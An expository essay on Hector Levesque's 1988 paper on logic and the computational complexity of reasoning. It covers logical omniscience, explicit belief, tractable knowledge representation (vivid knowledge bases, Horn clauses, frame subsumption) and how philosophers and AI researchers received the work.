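# Hector Levesque's "Logic and the Complexity of Reasoning" and the idea of limited reasoning

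## Logic, belief and computation before 1988

Hector Levesque, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, published "Logic and the Complexity of Reasoning" in the *Journal of Philosophical Logic* in 1988. He argued that logic can help to explain thinking only if the explanation takes into account how many steps the reasoning requires. The paper belongs to knowledge representation, the branch of artificial intelligence that studies how a system can store what it knows in a form it can reason with. It also addresses the older philosophical question of how many of the consequences of their beliefs people actually believe. Levesque had done much of the preparatory work in 1984 and 1985, partly with Ronald Brachman, his colleague at the Fairchild laboratory in Palo Alto.

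### Knowledge as a set of sentences

The work starts from an account of what it means for a machine to know something. Levesque and Brachman (1985), in *A Fundamental Tradeoff in Knowledge Representation and Reasoning*, took this account from Brian Smith, who called it the Knowledge Representation Hypothesis. A system fits the hypothesis if it contains structures that an outside observer can read as statements about the world, and if those same structures make the system behave as it does.

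Levesque and Brachman illustrated the idea of a knowledge base with two tiny programs that print the colours of things. The first has a separate printing instruction for snow, for grass and for the sky. The second has a list of facts (snow is white, grass is green, the sky is yellow) and one general instruction to look up a colour and print it. Both produce the same output, but only the second has a knowledge base, a set of sentences that record what the system knows, because only there can one pick out an item and describe what would make it true. The sky is deliberately yellow because "knowledge" in this field does not have to be true, and Levesque and Brachman admitted that "belief" might be the better word.

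A knowledge base would be of little use if it could return only the sentences entered into it. Researchers therefore proposed that the system should answer a question by determining whether a sentence must be true if everything in the knowledge base is true. This relation is called entailment. Premises entail a conclusion when the conclusion is true in every case in which the premises are true. On this view, reasoning means drawing entailed conclusions. For example, "Bill or George is a parent of Sue" and "Bill is not a parent of Sue" together entail "George is a parent of Sue", although neither sentence states this.

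### What entailment costs

First-order logic, which has names, predicates and the quantifiers "every" and "some", is the natural choice of language for such a knowledge base. In 1936 Alonzo Church proved that entailment in first-order logic is undecidable, meaning that no procedure can correctly determine, for every set of premises and every conclusion, whether the conclusion follows.

One option is to use only propositional logic, which has no quantifiers, only atoms (simple statements that are true or false) joined by "not", "and" and "or". Propositional logic does have a procedure for deciding whether a conclusion follows from its premises. The procedure builds a table with one row for every way of making the atoms true or false, and checks that the conclusion is true in every row where the premises are all true. Even a small knowledge base can have 100 atoms, which gives a table of 2^100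 rows. A machine that checked a billion rows a second would need about 4 × 10^13 years, nearly three thousand times the age of the universe.

That figure applies to only one method, though, and some problems have a fast method even when the obvious one is impractically slow. One could check whether two numbers share a divisor greater than 1 by trying every candidate, but Euclid's algorithm needs at most about five divisions per decimal digit of the smaller number. Arguing that entailment has no such shortcut requires complexity theory, which classifies problems by the best possible method for solving them.

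The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* sets out the standard convention that a problem is tractable if some method solves it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. The class of such problems is P. The class NP contains the problems in which a "yes" answer has a short proof that is quick to check. One of them is satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true or false to a sentence's atoms makes the sentence true, since any such assignment proves the "yes". The class co-NP contains the problems in which a "no" answer has such a proof. Propositional entailment belongs to co-NP, since a single assignment that makes the premises true and the conclusion false shows that the entailment fails.

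In 1971 Stephen Cook proved that satisfiability is NP-complete, so a tractable method for it would yield one for every problem in NP. Premises entail a conclusion exactly when the premises and the conclusion's negation are unsatisfiable together, which makes entailment co-NP-complete. Nobody has found a tractable method for any NP-complete or co-NP-complete problem, and most experts expect that none exists. That expectation is the reason to think general propositional reasoning is inherently slow, not the size of the truth table. It is still a conjecture, though Levesque and Brachman sometimes wrote as if it were a theorem ("there cannot be an algorithm") and put "strongly believed" in a footnote.

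Completeness results also concern the worst case. Levesque and Brachman granted that a program might do well on most questions and stall on only a few, but they thought the importance of those few depends on who is asking. A mathematician with an open problem can let a theorem prover run for months, while a robot that needs to know whether it is raining and where its umbrella is cannot wait on a low-level question that happens to be logically difficult. There was also no sound way to promise that hard questions would be rare, because no one could say what an "average" question looks like.

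They considered two obvious remedies and called both pseudo-solutions. Faster theorem provers can solve harder problems but still don't guarantee an answer. With a time limit, after which the program answers "unknown", they wrote that "we can guarantee getting an answer, but not the one we wanted." What the system believes then depends on the internal workings of one particular program, and no one can say what its answers mean in terms of truth.

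### Logical omniscience

Philosophers had encountered the same idealisation in the logic of belief. In 1962 Jaakko Hintikka modelled an agent's uncertainty as a set of possible worlds, each a complete way things might be as far as the agent can tell. The agent believes whatever is true in all of them. Klassen, McIlraith and Levesque (2015) explain in *Towards Tractable Inference for Resource-Bounded Agents* that if some sentences are true in every world in the set, so is anything they entail, so the agent believes every consequence of its beliefs. This property is called logical omniscience. A logically omniscient agent that knows the rules of chess also knows whether White can force a win. It believes every tautology, however long, and if two of its beliefs conflict, no world is left in the set and it believes everything.

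Klassen and colleagues cite two critics. In 1964 Castañeda found Hintikka's notion of knowledge much too strong, and Robert Stalnaker later pointed out that computation makes no sense for an agent who already has all the answers. Hintikka himself had mentioned, without favouring it, another reading of the formalism, in which the operator could pick out what follows from an agent's knowledge rather than the knowledge itself. Levesque took up this reading in a 1984 paper, "A Logic of Implicit and Explicit Belief". Implicit belief is whatever classically follows from what the agent believes, so omniscience about it is true by definition and harmless. Explicit belief is what the agent actually holds true, and it needs a logic of its own.

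### The logic of 1984

Levesque replaced possible worlds with situations. A world settles every atom, as true or as false. A situation may support the truth of an atom, its falsity, neither or both. One that supports neither is partial, like the view from a window that shows the street and nothing of the kitchen. One that supports both is incoherent; no such thing could exist, but an agent who has not noticed a conflict in its information may fail to rule it out. Support for longer sentences follows from support for the atoms:

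- A situation supports the truth of "not A" if it supports the falsity of A, and the falsity of "not A" if it supports the truth of A.
- It supports the truth of "A and B" if it supports the truth of both, and the falsity of "A and B" if it supports the falsity of at least one.
- "A or B" works the other way round, with one true part enough for truth and two false parts necessary for falsity.

The agent has a set of situations that it does not rule out. It explicitly believes a sentence, written B, if every situation in the set supports the sentence's truth. For implicit belief, written L, Levesque went back to worlds, filling the gaps in each situation in every way that produces a complete and coherent world. The agent implicitly believes whatever is true in all of these worlds. An incoherent situation cannot be completed this way, so it affects only explicit belief. The agent implicitly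 believes everything it explicitly believes, but the converse does not always hold.

Levesque showed that explicit belief in A guarantees explicit belief in C exactly when A tautologically entails C. Tautological entailment comes from relevance logic, a family of logics whose designers wanted premises to have some bearing on the conclusion. Unlike in classical logic, a contradiction doesn't entail every sentence, and not every sentence entails "p or not p". A situation can support both p and "not p" while supporting nothing about q, and a situation that supports q can leave p open. So an agent can have conflicting beliefs without believing everything, and it can fail to believe a tautology about a matter on which it has no information.

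The computational gain appears when sentences are in conjunctive normal form. A literal is an atom or its negation, a clause is a string of literals joined by "or", and a sentence in this form is a string of clauses joined by "and". Premises in this form tautologically entail a conclusion in this form if and only if each clause of the conclusion contains all the literals of some clause of the premises. With 10,000 clauses in the knowledge base and five in the question, checking entailment takes at most 50,000 comparisons of short lists, and the number of atoms hardly matters.

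*Reasoning About Knowledge* (Fagin, Halpern and colleagues, 1995) proves that the test is correct for a closely related logic, and the core of the proof carries over directly to situations. If some clause of the conclusion contains no clause of the premises, we can build a situation that supports every literal except those in that conclusion clause. Each clause of the premises has at least one literal that is not in the conclusion clause, so the situation supports all the premises but not the conclusion. Classical logic does not allow this construction, because the situation would often make an atom both true and false.

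An example shows the kind of inference that is lost. Let p be "today is Tuesday" and q "the library is open", and suppose the agent believes p and "not p or q" (either today is not Tuesday or the library is open). Classically q follows, but in Levesque's logic it does not, because the single clause q contains neither p nor "not p or q". A situation that supports both p and "not p", but neither q nor "not q", blocks the inference. Because this situation supports "not p", it also supports "not p or q". The agent therefore believes implicitly, but not explicitly, that the library is open. It does explicitly believe the similar claim that either the library is open or today both is and is not Tuesday.

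Fagin and colleagues point out that any "yes" from the weaker logic is also correct in classical logic, so a system can use the fast test and trust its positive answers. A "no" may be wrong by the classical standard, as it is in the library example.

Without the normal form, most of the gain disappears, because deciding tautological entailment between arbitrary propositional sentences is still co-NP-complete. Converting sentences to normal form first does not help in general, since their length can grow exponentially. For example, a disjunction of n pairs, "(a and b) or (c and d) or ...", becomes 2^n clauses. Fagin and colleagues reply that a knowledge base usually grows by small additions. If the system converts each new fact as it arrives, even exponential growth in that one fact is tolerable, as it is for a short question. I accept this argument for facts that people type in one at a time,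 but find it much less convincing for large specifications that arrive whole.

### Objections to the logic

Within a year, Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern extended the logic in *Belief, Awareness, and Limited Reasoning* (1985). Levesque's version covered a single agent with no beliefs about beliefs, while theirs covered several agents who can have beliefs about one another's beliefs. They also proposed two alternative logics. In the first, an agent must be aware of a concept before it can have any belief about it. In the second, an agent is a society of minds, each with its own cluster of beliefs, and the clusters may contradict each other. An agent may then believe p in one frame of mind and "if p then q" in another, and never infer q.

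Fagin and Halpern based their alternatives to Levesque's logic on the view that people fall short of logical omniscience for several different reasons, a point they stressed in the journal version of their paper, *Belief, awareness, and limited reasoning* (1988). Levesque's logic represents all these failures with odd situations, which do not always match the actual cause. For example, someone who believes that today is Tuesday and that the library is open on Tuesdays may fail to conclude that it is open today, probably because they have not thought about it. Levesque's logic can represent this failure only if the person considers possible a situation in which today both is and is not Tuesday.

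Moshe Vardi was working on the same problem. His 1986 models, as Klassen and colleagues describe them, represent an agent's state as a list of the propositions it believes. In these models, an agent who believes a sentence also believes every classically equivalent one, so an agent who believes one tautology believes them all. Levesque's logic avoids this fault. In *On the complexity of epistemic reasoning*, Vardi (1989) found that reasoning about what an agent knows becomes harder when the agent can combine separate items of knowledge. This ability raises the problem from NP to PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. Levesque's agent has this ability, since anyone who explicitly believes A and explicitly believes B also believes "A and B". But Vardi's result concerns the difficulty of reasoning about the agent, and the agent's own reasoning can be much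 easier.

The most serious objection is that Levesque's agents are still logically omniscient, but in a weaker logic. In *A nonstandard approach to the logical omniscience problem*, Fagin, Halpern and Vardi (1995) showed that these agents are perfect reasoners in a nonstandard propositional logic related to relevance logic. They miss some classical consequences of their beliefs, but they never miss a consequence that holds in the nonstandard logic, however long or complicated the sentences are.

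A fair reply is that perfect reasoning is implausible in a real agent mainly because it takes too much computation, so if the weaker logic takes little, an agent could well be perfect at it. Fagin and colleagues similarly suggest in their book that closure under a weaker kind of implication may not be so unreasonable. Sedlar and Vigiani, in *Relevant Reasoners in a Classical World*, credit Levesque with an early version of this middle way between agents whose beliefs obey no logic and agents who believe every classical consequence of their beliefs. The reply works for knowledge bases in conjunctive normal form, but it fails for arbitrary sentences, where perfect reasoning is as computationally hard in the weaker logic as in the classical one.

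An agent that handles thousands of clauses without error but cannot make one obvious inference is a strange model of limited reasoning. Levesque and others later turned to numbered levels of belief, where higher levels allow more conclusions but require more effort.

### Expressiveness against tractability

The logic of explicit belief keeps the language but weakens the inference. Another approach is to keep classical entailment and restrict what the language can express. Brachman and Levesque examined this approach in the same year, and their main result shows that even a small difference between languages can matter.

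They studied frames, a popular way of storing knowledge as descriptions of types of things. Brachman and Levesque (1984), in *The Tractability of Subsumption in Frame-Based Description Languages*, reduced the usual features of such systems to four operators:

- AND joins descriptions: an adult and a male and a person.
- ALL restricts everything that stands in some relation: something all of whose children are doctors.
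- SOME requires that there be at least one: something that has a child.
- RESTR narrows the relation itself: "child who is male", in other words "son".

The problem is to decide whether one description subsumes another, which means that, by the meaning of the descriptions alone, everything that fits the second must fit the first. For example, "person" subsumes "person each of whose male friends is a doctor". A frame system constantly needs this test to arrange its types from general to specific.

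Without RESTR, the test is fast. It first removes nested ANDs, so that each description becomes a flat list of parts. It then combines everything a description requires of the same relation, so that "all children are rich" and "all children are doctors" become "all children are rich doctors". Finally, it looks for a match for each part of the more general description among the parts of the more specific one, repeating the procedure inside each ALL. Brachman and Levesque proved that this always gives the right answer and that the number of steps grows with the square of the length of the descriptions.

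Matching part by part no longer works with RESTR. For example, if a person has a friend who is a Canadian dentist, all their Canadian friends are athletic and employed, and all their friends who are employed dentists are overworked, then they must have a friend who is both athletic and overworked. No single part of the description contains that conclusion, so one has to apply the other conditions to the Canadian dentist in turn. The language has no "not" or "or", but RESTR introduces both indirectly, since "every rich child is a doctor" means that every child is either not rich or a doctor.

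Brachman and Levesque showed that a fast test for subsumption is unlikely. They gave a quick way to translate propositional sentences in conjunctive normal form into descriptions, such that one sentence entails another exactly when the second one's description subsumes the first one's. A fast test for subsumption would therefore also be a fast test for entailment. Their 1984 paper calls the problem co-NP-complete, but the translation by itself shows only that it is at least as hard as any problem in co-NP. They made this weaker claim a year later, and it is enough to make a fast test unlikely. They spoke of a "computational cliff" and were unsettled that one could not foresee it by intuition. Two other additions, one for counting ("at least two") and one for chaining relations ("child of a child"), look at least as likely to make subsumption hard. Yet the system can include both, and so describe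 a person with at least two grandchildren, and still test subsumption quickly.

Much of the difficulty comes from having to consider cases. In *The Tradeoff between Expressiveness and Tractability*, teaching material based on their textbook, Brachman and Levesque (2005) illustrate this with school algebra. A set of linear equations is easy to solve, but if the problem consists of 30 pairs of equations, and in each pair one equation or the other holds, the standard method has to solve about a billion systems.

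This led Levesque and Brachman to an unusual account of the purpose of expressive power. Mathematicians use first-order logic to describe infinite collections, but in a knowledge base it mostly serves to leave details unspecified. "Bill or George is a parent of Sue" leaves open which man is the parent, and "Bill has a male cousin" leaves open who the cousin is. A database cannot leave such details open. If it lists the courses a computer science department offers, one can find the number of courses by counting the entries. Suppose the list has two courses, one of them 373, and someone adds that 373 is the department's only odd-numbered course and that 148 or 149 also belongs to the department. There are now three courses, but finding this out requires ruling out 149 because it is odd, not just counting entries.

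In the tradeoff Levesque and Brachman described, a language that lets its users leave more unsaid is harder to reason with. They placed databases at one end and full first-order logic at the other, with frames, semantic networks and programs built from Horn clauses (simple if-then rules and facts) in between. They did not think any position was best. A system that must acquire its knowledge piecemeal may need all of first-order logic and have to accept the difficulty of reasoning with it.

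Levesque and Brachman also remarked that people can reason with very incomplete knowledge when they must, but apparently only by switching into a special mode, the one they use for logic puzzles. Someone reading a geography book seems to deal with very few "or"s. The two researchers had no experiments to support this, and they left open which kinds of incomplete knowledge people handle easily.

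## The 1988 argument and its ways to make reasoning affordable

Levesque first presented the paper in 1987, in seminars at York University, Carnegie Mellon, Harvard, the University of Western Ontario and the University of California at San Diego. That same year, AI researchers debated in a journal issue whether logic could explain thinking at all, and Levesque wrote the issue's introduction.

### The dispute over logic in 1987

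"A Critique of Pure Reason", by the Yale computer scientist Drew McDermott, started the debate. McDermott attacked logicism, the view that most reasoning is deduction and that one can write down the knowledge a program needs before writing the program. Reichgelt (1987), who summarised the paper, counted Pat Hayes, John McCarthy, Bob Moore, James Allen, Jerry Hobbs and McDermott himself among the logicists, so McDermott was also renouncing his own earlier view.

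McDermott rejected six defences of logicism. One was that newer logics, which let a system withdraw a conclusion, would repair the faults of the older logic. He and Steve Hanks had found a simple story that these newer logics got wrong, in which someone loads a gun, waits, and fires it at Fred. The logics could not conclude that Fred dies, because they equally allowed a version in which the gun somehow became unloaded during the wait.

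*Computational Intelligence* printed McDermott's paper with replies in August 1987. In *Logic, Rationality, and Rational Psychology*, Doyle (1987) largely agreed with McDermott. Doyle argued that most of the conclusions that follow from an agent's beliefs are useless to it, and that the beliefs alone cannot determine which ones are worth drawing. Two agents with the same beliefs may act intelligently or stupidly depending on what they want, so Doyle thought a theory of reasoning had to cover preferences and plans as well. In *Searching Beyond Reason*, Bobrow and Stefik (1987) thought McDermott had not gone far enough. They granted that logic can show a line of reasoning to be sound once someone has found it, but they hoped the study of search guided by knowledge would explain how to find it.

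McCarthy defended logic in his draft notes of October 1986, *Notes on McDermott's Critique of Pure Reason*. He called it "the only game in town" and bet that anyone who devised a rival way to express common-sense knowledge would end up "reintroducing most of logic". He reported that his group had already found two formalisms that handle the story of Fred. He conceded that working out why a soda cup is empty takes more than deduction, but considered deduction an essential part of the process.

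Levesque's paper appeared in November 1988 in a special issue of the *Journal of Philosophical Logic*, which Thomason introduced in *Philosophical logic and artificial intelligence* (1988). Kluwer published a book developed from the issue in 1989, with Levesque's paper as a chapter. Doyle's *Review of Philosophical Logic and Artificial Intelligence* (1991) quotes Thomason's case for bringing the two fields together. Thomason argued that philosophers had lacked sound methods for justifying the choice of one logic over another, and that AI supplied a new test, that a logical theory should "inspire the design of high performance AI algorithms". Levesque applied much the same test to logic as an account of thinking.

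### The argument in steps

According to Doyle's review, Levesque's thesis has two parts. The first is that logic helps to explain thinking once one accounts for the computation it requires. This was a reply to much of modern psychology, which had concluded that logic has little to do with how people think. The second is that some of the ways people depart from classical logic are closely related to the departures that keep logical reasoning tractable.

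The first part draws on an argument that runs through the work of Levesque and his colleagues in these years. One can set it out as follows:

1. People answer everyday questions quickly.
2. They draw on a very large body of knowledge to do so, and much of it is incomplete.
3. In a language rich enough for such knowledge, no procedure can determine classical entailment both correctly and quickly for every knowledge base and every question.
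4. Human reasoning is a kind of computation and has the same limits as any other.
5. Therefore people's everyday reasoning falls short of full classical entailment.

The third premise is a mathematical claim that is a theorem for first-order logic but depends, for propositional logic, on the conjecture that P and NP differ. *Efficient Reasoning*, a later survey by Greiner, Darken and Santoso, describes an ideal reasoner that can store any fact, gives all the correct answers and no others, and is efficient. The survey calls this reasoner "provably impossible".

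The other three premises are empirical. In *Vivid Knowledge and Tractable Reasoning*, Etherington, Borgida and colleagues (1989) started from the first one and offered no measurements for it, though few people would dispute it. They also wanted far more speed than tractability guarantees. A method that reads once through everything an agent knows is tractable by the usual definition, but it would be far too slow for a person asked where the milk is. They argued that for simple questions, the effort has to grow more slowly than the knowledge base.

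The conclusion does not quite follow from the premises. Premise 3 concerns the worst case, so an agent could satisfy all four premises while reasoning classically if it stalled on only a few rare questions, a possibility Levesque and Brachman had granted. To exclude this agent, the argument must add either that everyday life contains enough hard questions or that a reasoner must be fast every time. Nebel (1992), in *Computational Complexity and KR&R*, cites the 1988 paper for the second view, that any computation that models intelligent behaviour must be tractable in the worst case. He agrees in principle but wants finer distinctions than tractable and intractable.

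The claim about human departures from logic is bolder. It requires facts about how people err, which only psychologists can supply, and a judgement that those errors resemble the restrictions computer scientists use. Even a close resemblance would not show that people make the errors because full logical reasoning takes too much computation. Calling any particular departure "necessary" is also too strong. If P and NP differ, some restriction is unavoidable, but several quite different ones will do, and we cannot tell from mathematics alone which of them people use.

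### Reasoning by cases

Incomplete knowledge forces a reasoner to consider cases even in everyday matters. Suppose a system knows that at least one of Ann and Bob has the key to the office. It also knows that if Ann has the key, the office is open, and that if Bob has the key, the office is open. Neither rule applies directly, because the system does not know who has the key. Classical logic can still establish that the office is open by considering each case, since the conclusion is the same in both.

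An example this small has a shortcut, which is to suppose that the office is not open. Then neither Ann nor Bob has the key, which contradicts the first sentence. The shortcut fails if opening the office also takes an alarm code, which Carol or Dan knows, and the system has a separate rule for each of the four pairs, such as "if Ann has the key and Carol knows the code, the office is open." Supposing that the office is closed now shows only that no pair has both the key and the code. The system must also suppose that Ann has the key, find that neither Carol nor Dan can then know the code, which is a contradiction, and do the same for Bob. More uncertainties of this kind can multiply the cases, as the pairs of alternative equations did in the algebra problem.

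In 1985 Armin Haken proved that resolution, the method behind many theorem provers of the time, cannot always avoid the cases, though perhaps a cleverer proof method could. Resolution has a single rule, which takes two clauses, one containing an atom and the other its negation, removes both, and joins what is left. For example, it derives "Bob has the key or the office is open" from "Ann has the key or Bob has the key" and "Ann does not have the key or the office is open". To prove a conclusion, the program adds the conclusion's negation to the premises and applies the rule until it reaches a contradiction.

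Haken studied the pigeonhole principle, which holds that when there is one more pigeon than holes, the pigeons cannot each have their own hole. The propositional version uses an atom for each pairing of a pigeon with a hole, so eleven pigeons and ten holes give 110 atoms. It has 561 clauses, with 11 clauses requiring each pigeon to have a hole and 550 clauses preventing any two pigeons from sharing one. Haken showed that the length of the shortest resolution proof grows exponentially with the number of holes. Even a prover that always guessed the best next step would take too long, because the proof is too long to write down.

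Haken's result is a theorem and does not depend on whether P and NP differ, but it applies only to resolution. In 1976 Stephen Cook had found short proofs of the pigeonhole principle in extended resolution, which lets the prover introduce new atoms as abbreviations, and a person can see the answer by counting. Levesque cited Haken's result in the 1988 paper. It supports the premise that general-purpose deduction takes a lot of computation, but it has little bearing on everyday questions because few of them resemble the pigeonhole clauses.

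### Vivid knowledge bases

According to Doyle's review, Levesque's paper summarises these ways to make reasoning tractable: vivid representations, Horn and semi-Horn databases, relevance logic, nonmonotonic reasoning, and the simulation of general logical inference. Vividness was Levesque's own idea, from his 1986 paper "Making Believers out of Computers". Etherington and colleagues repeat his example, in which a knowledge base is vivid about two men's drinking if it contains "Dan drank 7 ounces of gin" and "Jack drank 6 ounces of gin". It is not vivid if it contains only that they drank 13 ounces together and that Dan had one more one-ounce drink than Jack. Both versions imply the same amounts, but the second requires the reader to work them out.

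Brachman and Levesque later gave an exact definition of vividness. In propositional logic, a knowledge base is vivid if it is a set of literals containing each atom or its negation, but not both. Only one state of the world then fits the knowledge base. This removes the need to reason by cases, because "A or B" follows from a vivid knowledge base only if A follows or B follows. The system can therefore break any question into atoms and look each one up.

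Completeness makes reasoning easy only if the knowledge base also states the answers explicitly. Suppose it contains "Ann or Bob has the key", "if Ann has the key, so does Bob" and "Ann and Bob do not both have the key". These sentences settle who has the key, since they imply that Bob does and Ann does not. But the system has to work this out, and in a large knowledge base of this kind that can be as hard as any other propositional reasoning.

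For statements about objects, the system stores a list of positive facts. It assumes that anything missing from the list is false, that the objects it names are the only ones, and that different names refer to different objects. To find out whether some employee has a key, it tries the names one after another. When a fact changes, the system only has to update the matching entry. Long questions with many nested uses of "every" and "some" can still take a long time to answer, because the combinations of names multiply.

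Such a list works somewhat like a picture or a scale model. McDermott had asked how a program could determine whether a paper clip would work as a key chain. In reply, Bobrow and Stefik cited Levesque's vivid representations and suggested that a three-dimensional model of the objects would make some of the necessary inferences easy. Etherington and colleagues thought that much of what people perceive comes to them in vivid form. Language is the main source of information that isn't vivid, since a speaker can easily say that Ann or Bob has the key without saying which.

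A vivid knowledge base has no place for that sentence, so the system has to do something else with it:

- It can choose, and store "Ann has the key", either at random or because Ann usually has it. Then it quickly concludes that the office is open. But it now believes more than anyone told it, and if Bob has the key it will send visitors to the wrong person.
- It can store something vaguer, such as "a member of staff has the key". This is true if Ann and Bob are both on the staff, but the rules about Ann and Bob no longer apply. The system can conclude that the office is open only if it also has a rule that covers any member of staff.
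- It can leave the sentence out. Because it treats missing facts as false, it will then deny that Ann has the key and deny that Bob has it, which contradicts the information it received.

Levesque suggested in 1986 that people sometimes settle on one reading of vague and ambiguous information and carry on. He argued that they receive so much of this information that doing so is often good enough, or even unavoidable.

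The Bell Laboratories group, which included Brachman, mostly developed the vaguer option. They called the process of making a knowledge base vivid "vivification". It starts with simple rules. If the knowledge base contains "Socrates is a man" and "all men are mortal", the system adds "Socrates is mortal" before anyone asks a question. If the knowledge base also contains "Ophelia is a woman" but has no rule about women, the system will answer that Ophelia is not mortal. The group proved that, for rules and facts this simple, one would get exactly the same answers from the original sentences by treating anything that does not follow from them as false.

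They used a hierarchy of types to handle alternatives. Given that Joe is a teacher or a professor, the system stores that he is an instructor. "A professor or a doctor" becomes "a professional", which leaves open the possibility that he is a lawyer. "A lawyer or a shark" becomes "a thing". Similarly, they stored "Joe or Bill is a teacher" as the fact that an unnamed individual of some suitable type is a teacher. They also marked which facts were unknown because of vagueness, so that the system would not deny each alternative separately. The time to answer a question then grew only in proportion to the question's length, and more slowly than the number of facts.

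How useful the answers are depends on whether the hierarchy has types that fit the alternatives people meet in ordinary life. The group called this an open empirical question and had no data on it. They described a pair of alternatives as "natural" if a nearby type covers both, and admitted that this begged the question, because they assumed that whoever built the hierarchy would include the natural types. Unlike choosing one of the alternatives, storing a vaguer fact never adds a false belief to true information.

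McDermott had objected to special representations because a system that also had to reason with the facts in other ways would need to store each one twice. The Bell Laboratories design does store facts twice. It keeps the original sentences alongside the vivid version, looks in the vivid version first, and turns to slower reasoning with the originals if the answer is inadequate and the question is important enough. Bobrow and Stefik had similarly replied to McDermott that a program can translate knowledge from one form to another and keep the versions consistent.

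### Horn clauses

Horn clauses can express more than a vivid knowledge base can. A Horn clause is a disjunction with at most one unnegated atom. For example, "not A or not B or C" is a Horn clause equivalent to the rule "if A and B, then C". A single fact is also a Horn clause, as are both rules about the office. "Ann or Bob has the key" is not, because it has two unnegated atoms.

In 1984 William Dowling and Jean Gallier published a method for propositional Horn clauses whose running time is proportional to the length of the knowledge base. One can picture the method as giving each rule a counter for the conditions not yet established. When the system establishes a fact, it lowers the counter of every rule that has the fact as a condition, and when a counter reaches zero, it establishes that rule's conclusion. The running time stays proportional to length because the system handles each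 occurrence of an atom only once. The method is a form of unit propagation, which repeatedly uses sentences known to be true or false to simplify the others.

The method finds every atom that follows from a set of rules and facts. Suppose the atoms it establishes are true and all others are false. Every rule then holds, because the method would have established the conclusion of any rule whose conditions were all true. The other atoms can therefore be false while all the rules and facts hold, so none of those atoms follows. This argument fails for "Ann or Bob has the key", because the sentence is false when both of its atoms are false.

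A system that reasons with Horn clauses thus gives exactly the answers of classical logic, but its user cannot record that one of several alternatives is true without saying which. A few exceptions are manageable. If ten sentences each state two alternatives and everything else is Horn, the system can run the fast method once for each of the 1,024 combinations and accept what follows in every run. Each further sentence of this kind doubles the number of runs.

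### Weaker logics, defaults and deliberate logic

With relevance logic, the basis of Levesque's 1984 logic of belief, the system can keep the sentence about Ann and Bob but no longer makes the inference. An agent can explicitly believe that sentence and both rules without explicitly believing that the office is open.

Nonmonotonic reasoning departs from classical logic in the opposite direction, by adding conclusions that do not strictly follow. Adding premises never removes conclusions in classical logic. Thomas and Vollmer explain in *Complexity of Non-Monotonic Logics* that new facts can make a nonmonotonic system withdraw conclusions it had validly drawn. For example, a system that assumes that birds fly will conclude that Tweety the bird flies, and will withdraw this conclusion when told that Tweety is a penguin. Similarly, a system that assumes missing facts are false stops treating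 a fact as false as soon as someone adds it.

Using defaults may not reduce the computation that reasoning requires. Before applying one, the system has to check that what it already knows does not rule it out, and this check can be as hard as any question of entailment. Etherington and colleagues noted that formal theories of common-sense reasoning had often turned out "even less tractable than logical deduction".

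Defaults can save effort if the system uses them to fill gaps in its knowledge and then reasons from the completed picture. Etherington and colleagues give the example of an agent who has to build a fire with logs 24 inches long and does not know the width of the fireplace. Fireplaces are typically 30 inches wide, so she assumes that the logs will fit and carries some in. Without the default, she would need a branching plan in which she measures the fireplace and cuts the logs if it is too narrow. If her assumption is wrong, she corrects it and plans again. This method is faster but risks error. The risk is acceptable when mistakes are easy to notice and repair, but not for tasks such as checking a train's brakes.

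Filling in the gaps can itself be hard to compute. In a 1988 paper that Levesque cited, Bart Selman and Henry Kautz found that choosing the most preferred complete picture is NP-hard in general (at least as hard as any problem in NP), but tractable if the preferences are not circular. In a later paper they studied Raymond Reiter's default logic, in which a set of defaults may allow several acceptable pictures. For a broad class of cases, a program can find one of these quickly, but it is almost always hard to determine whether a fact holds in all of them. A fast reasoner therefore has to commit to one picture without comparing it with the others. This is close to Doyle's proposal, in reply to McDermott, that a default is a preference for making an assumption and that applying one is a choice.

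The last remedy on the list, the simulation of general logical inference, probably means something like what people do with a logic puzzle. A reasoner whose quick, built-in inferences are limited can still carry out a general proof procedure deliberately, one step at a time, by treating the sentences as objects to write down and manipulate. Hard problems take no less computation this way, but the reasoner can keep that work out of ordinary thinking and do it only when a question seems worth the time.

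## How philosophers, psychologists and AI researchers received it

The editor, Thomason, was the first philosopher to comment, in an introduction to the 1989 book that discusses the collection as a whole. In the passages that Doyle quotes, Thomason regretted that most philosophers associate AI only with the question of whether computers can think, which they can discuss without knowing any AI in detail. He was more interested in using AI to test logics. Rudolf Carnap once imagined working out what a word means to a robot by studying its internal structure, and Thomason wrote that this thought experiment "has become a reality".

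In his review, Doyle praised the book as a standard for both fields and pointed out that only two of its eight contributors, Thomason and David Israel, had trained as philosophers. He summarized Levesque's paper but did not evaluate it, and he did not discuss whether people's departures from logic resemble the ones that make reasoning computationally tractable.

Philosophers have written little about the paper. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic-Based Artificial Intelligence* (2003) notes that very few papers in the *Journal of Philosophical Logic* deal with complexity theory, although the journal shares many other topics with knowledge representation. AI researchers had largely stopped citing philosophers. In an influential 1969 paper on logical AI, 35 of the 58 references were to philosophical logic, compared with 12 of 522 in a sample of papers from the first conference on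 knowledge representation, in 1989.

In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson was surprised that complexity theory had influenced philosophy much less than computability theory, which asks what a machine can work out given unlimited time. He suspected that complexity theorists were partly to blame for not explaining what they had to offer. His essay treats logical omniscience as one of the problems complexity theory can clarify. It cites Levesque for work on the Turing test, but is not a reply to him. Aaronson considered an article by the philosopher Christopher Cherniak to be among the writings closest in spirit to his own.

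### Cherniak's minimal agent

Cherniak had reached a similar position independently. Levesque cites Cherniak's book *Minimal Rationality* (1986), parts of which come from his 1977 doctoral thesis at Berkeley.

Cherniak's book argues that to have beliefs at all, an agent must make some, but not all, of the inferences that are appropriate to its beliefs and desires. Philosophers had often assumed that an agent must be ideally rational, drawing every sound inference from its beliefs and never holding inconsistent ones. Cherniak objected that no human being could meet this condition, so nobody would have any beliefs. But he thought some inference was required, because we could make no sense of a creature that drew none from what it supposedly believed.

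Cherniak's numerical example concerns an agent that uses a truth table to check its beliefs for consistency. A computer that checked one row in the time light takes to cross a proton, and ran for 20 billion years (a common estimate of the universe's age at the time), would not finish the table for 138 logically independent beliefs. It would get through roughly 10^41 of the table's approximately 3.5 × 10^41 rows. For methods other than truth tables, Cherniak relied on Cook's theorem.

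Cherniak's "some, but not all" condition is much vaguer than Levesque's logic, which determines exactly what an agent explicitly believes. Fagin, Halpern and Vardi objected that Levesque's agent is still a perfect reasoner in a weaker logic. This objection does not apply to Cherniak's condition because the condition is vague, but the vagueness also makes it hard to test.

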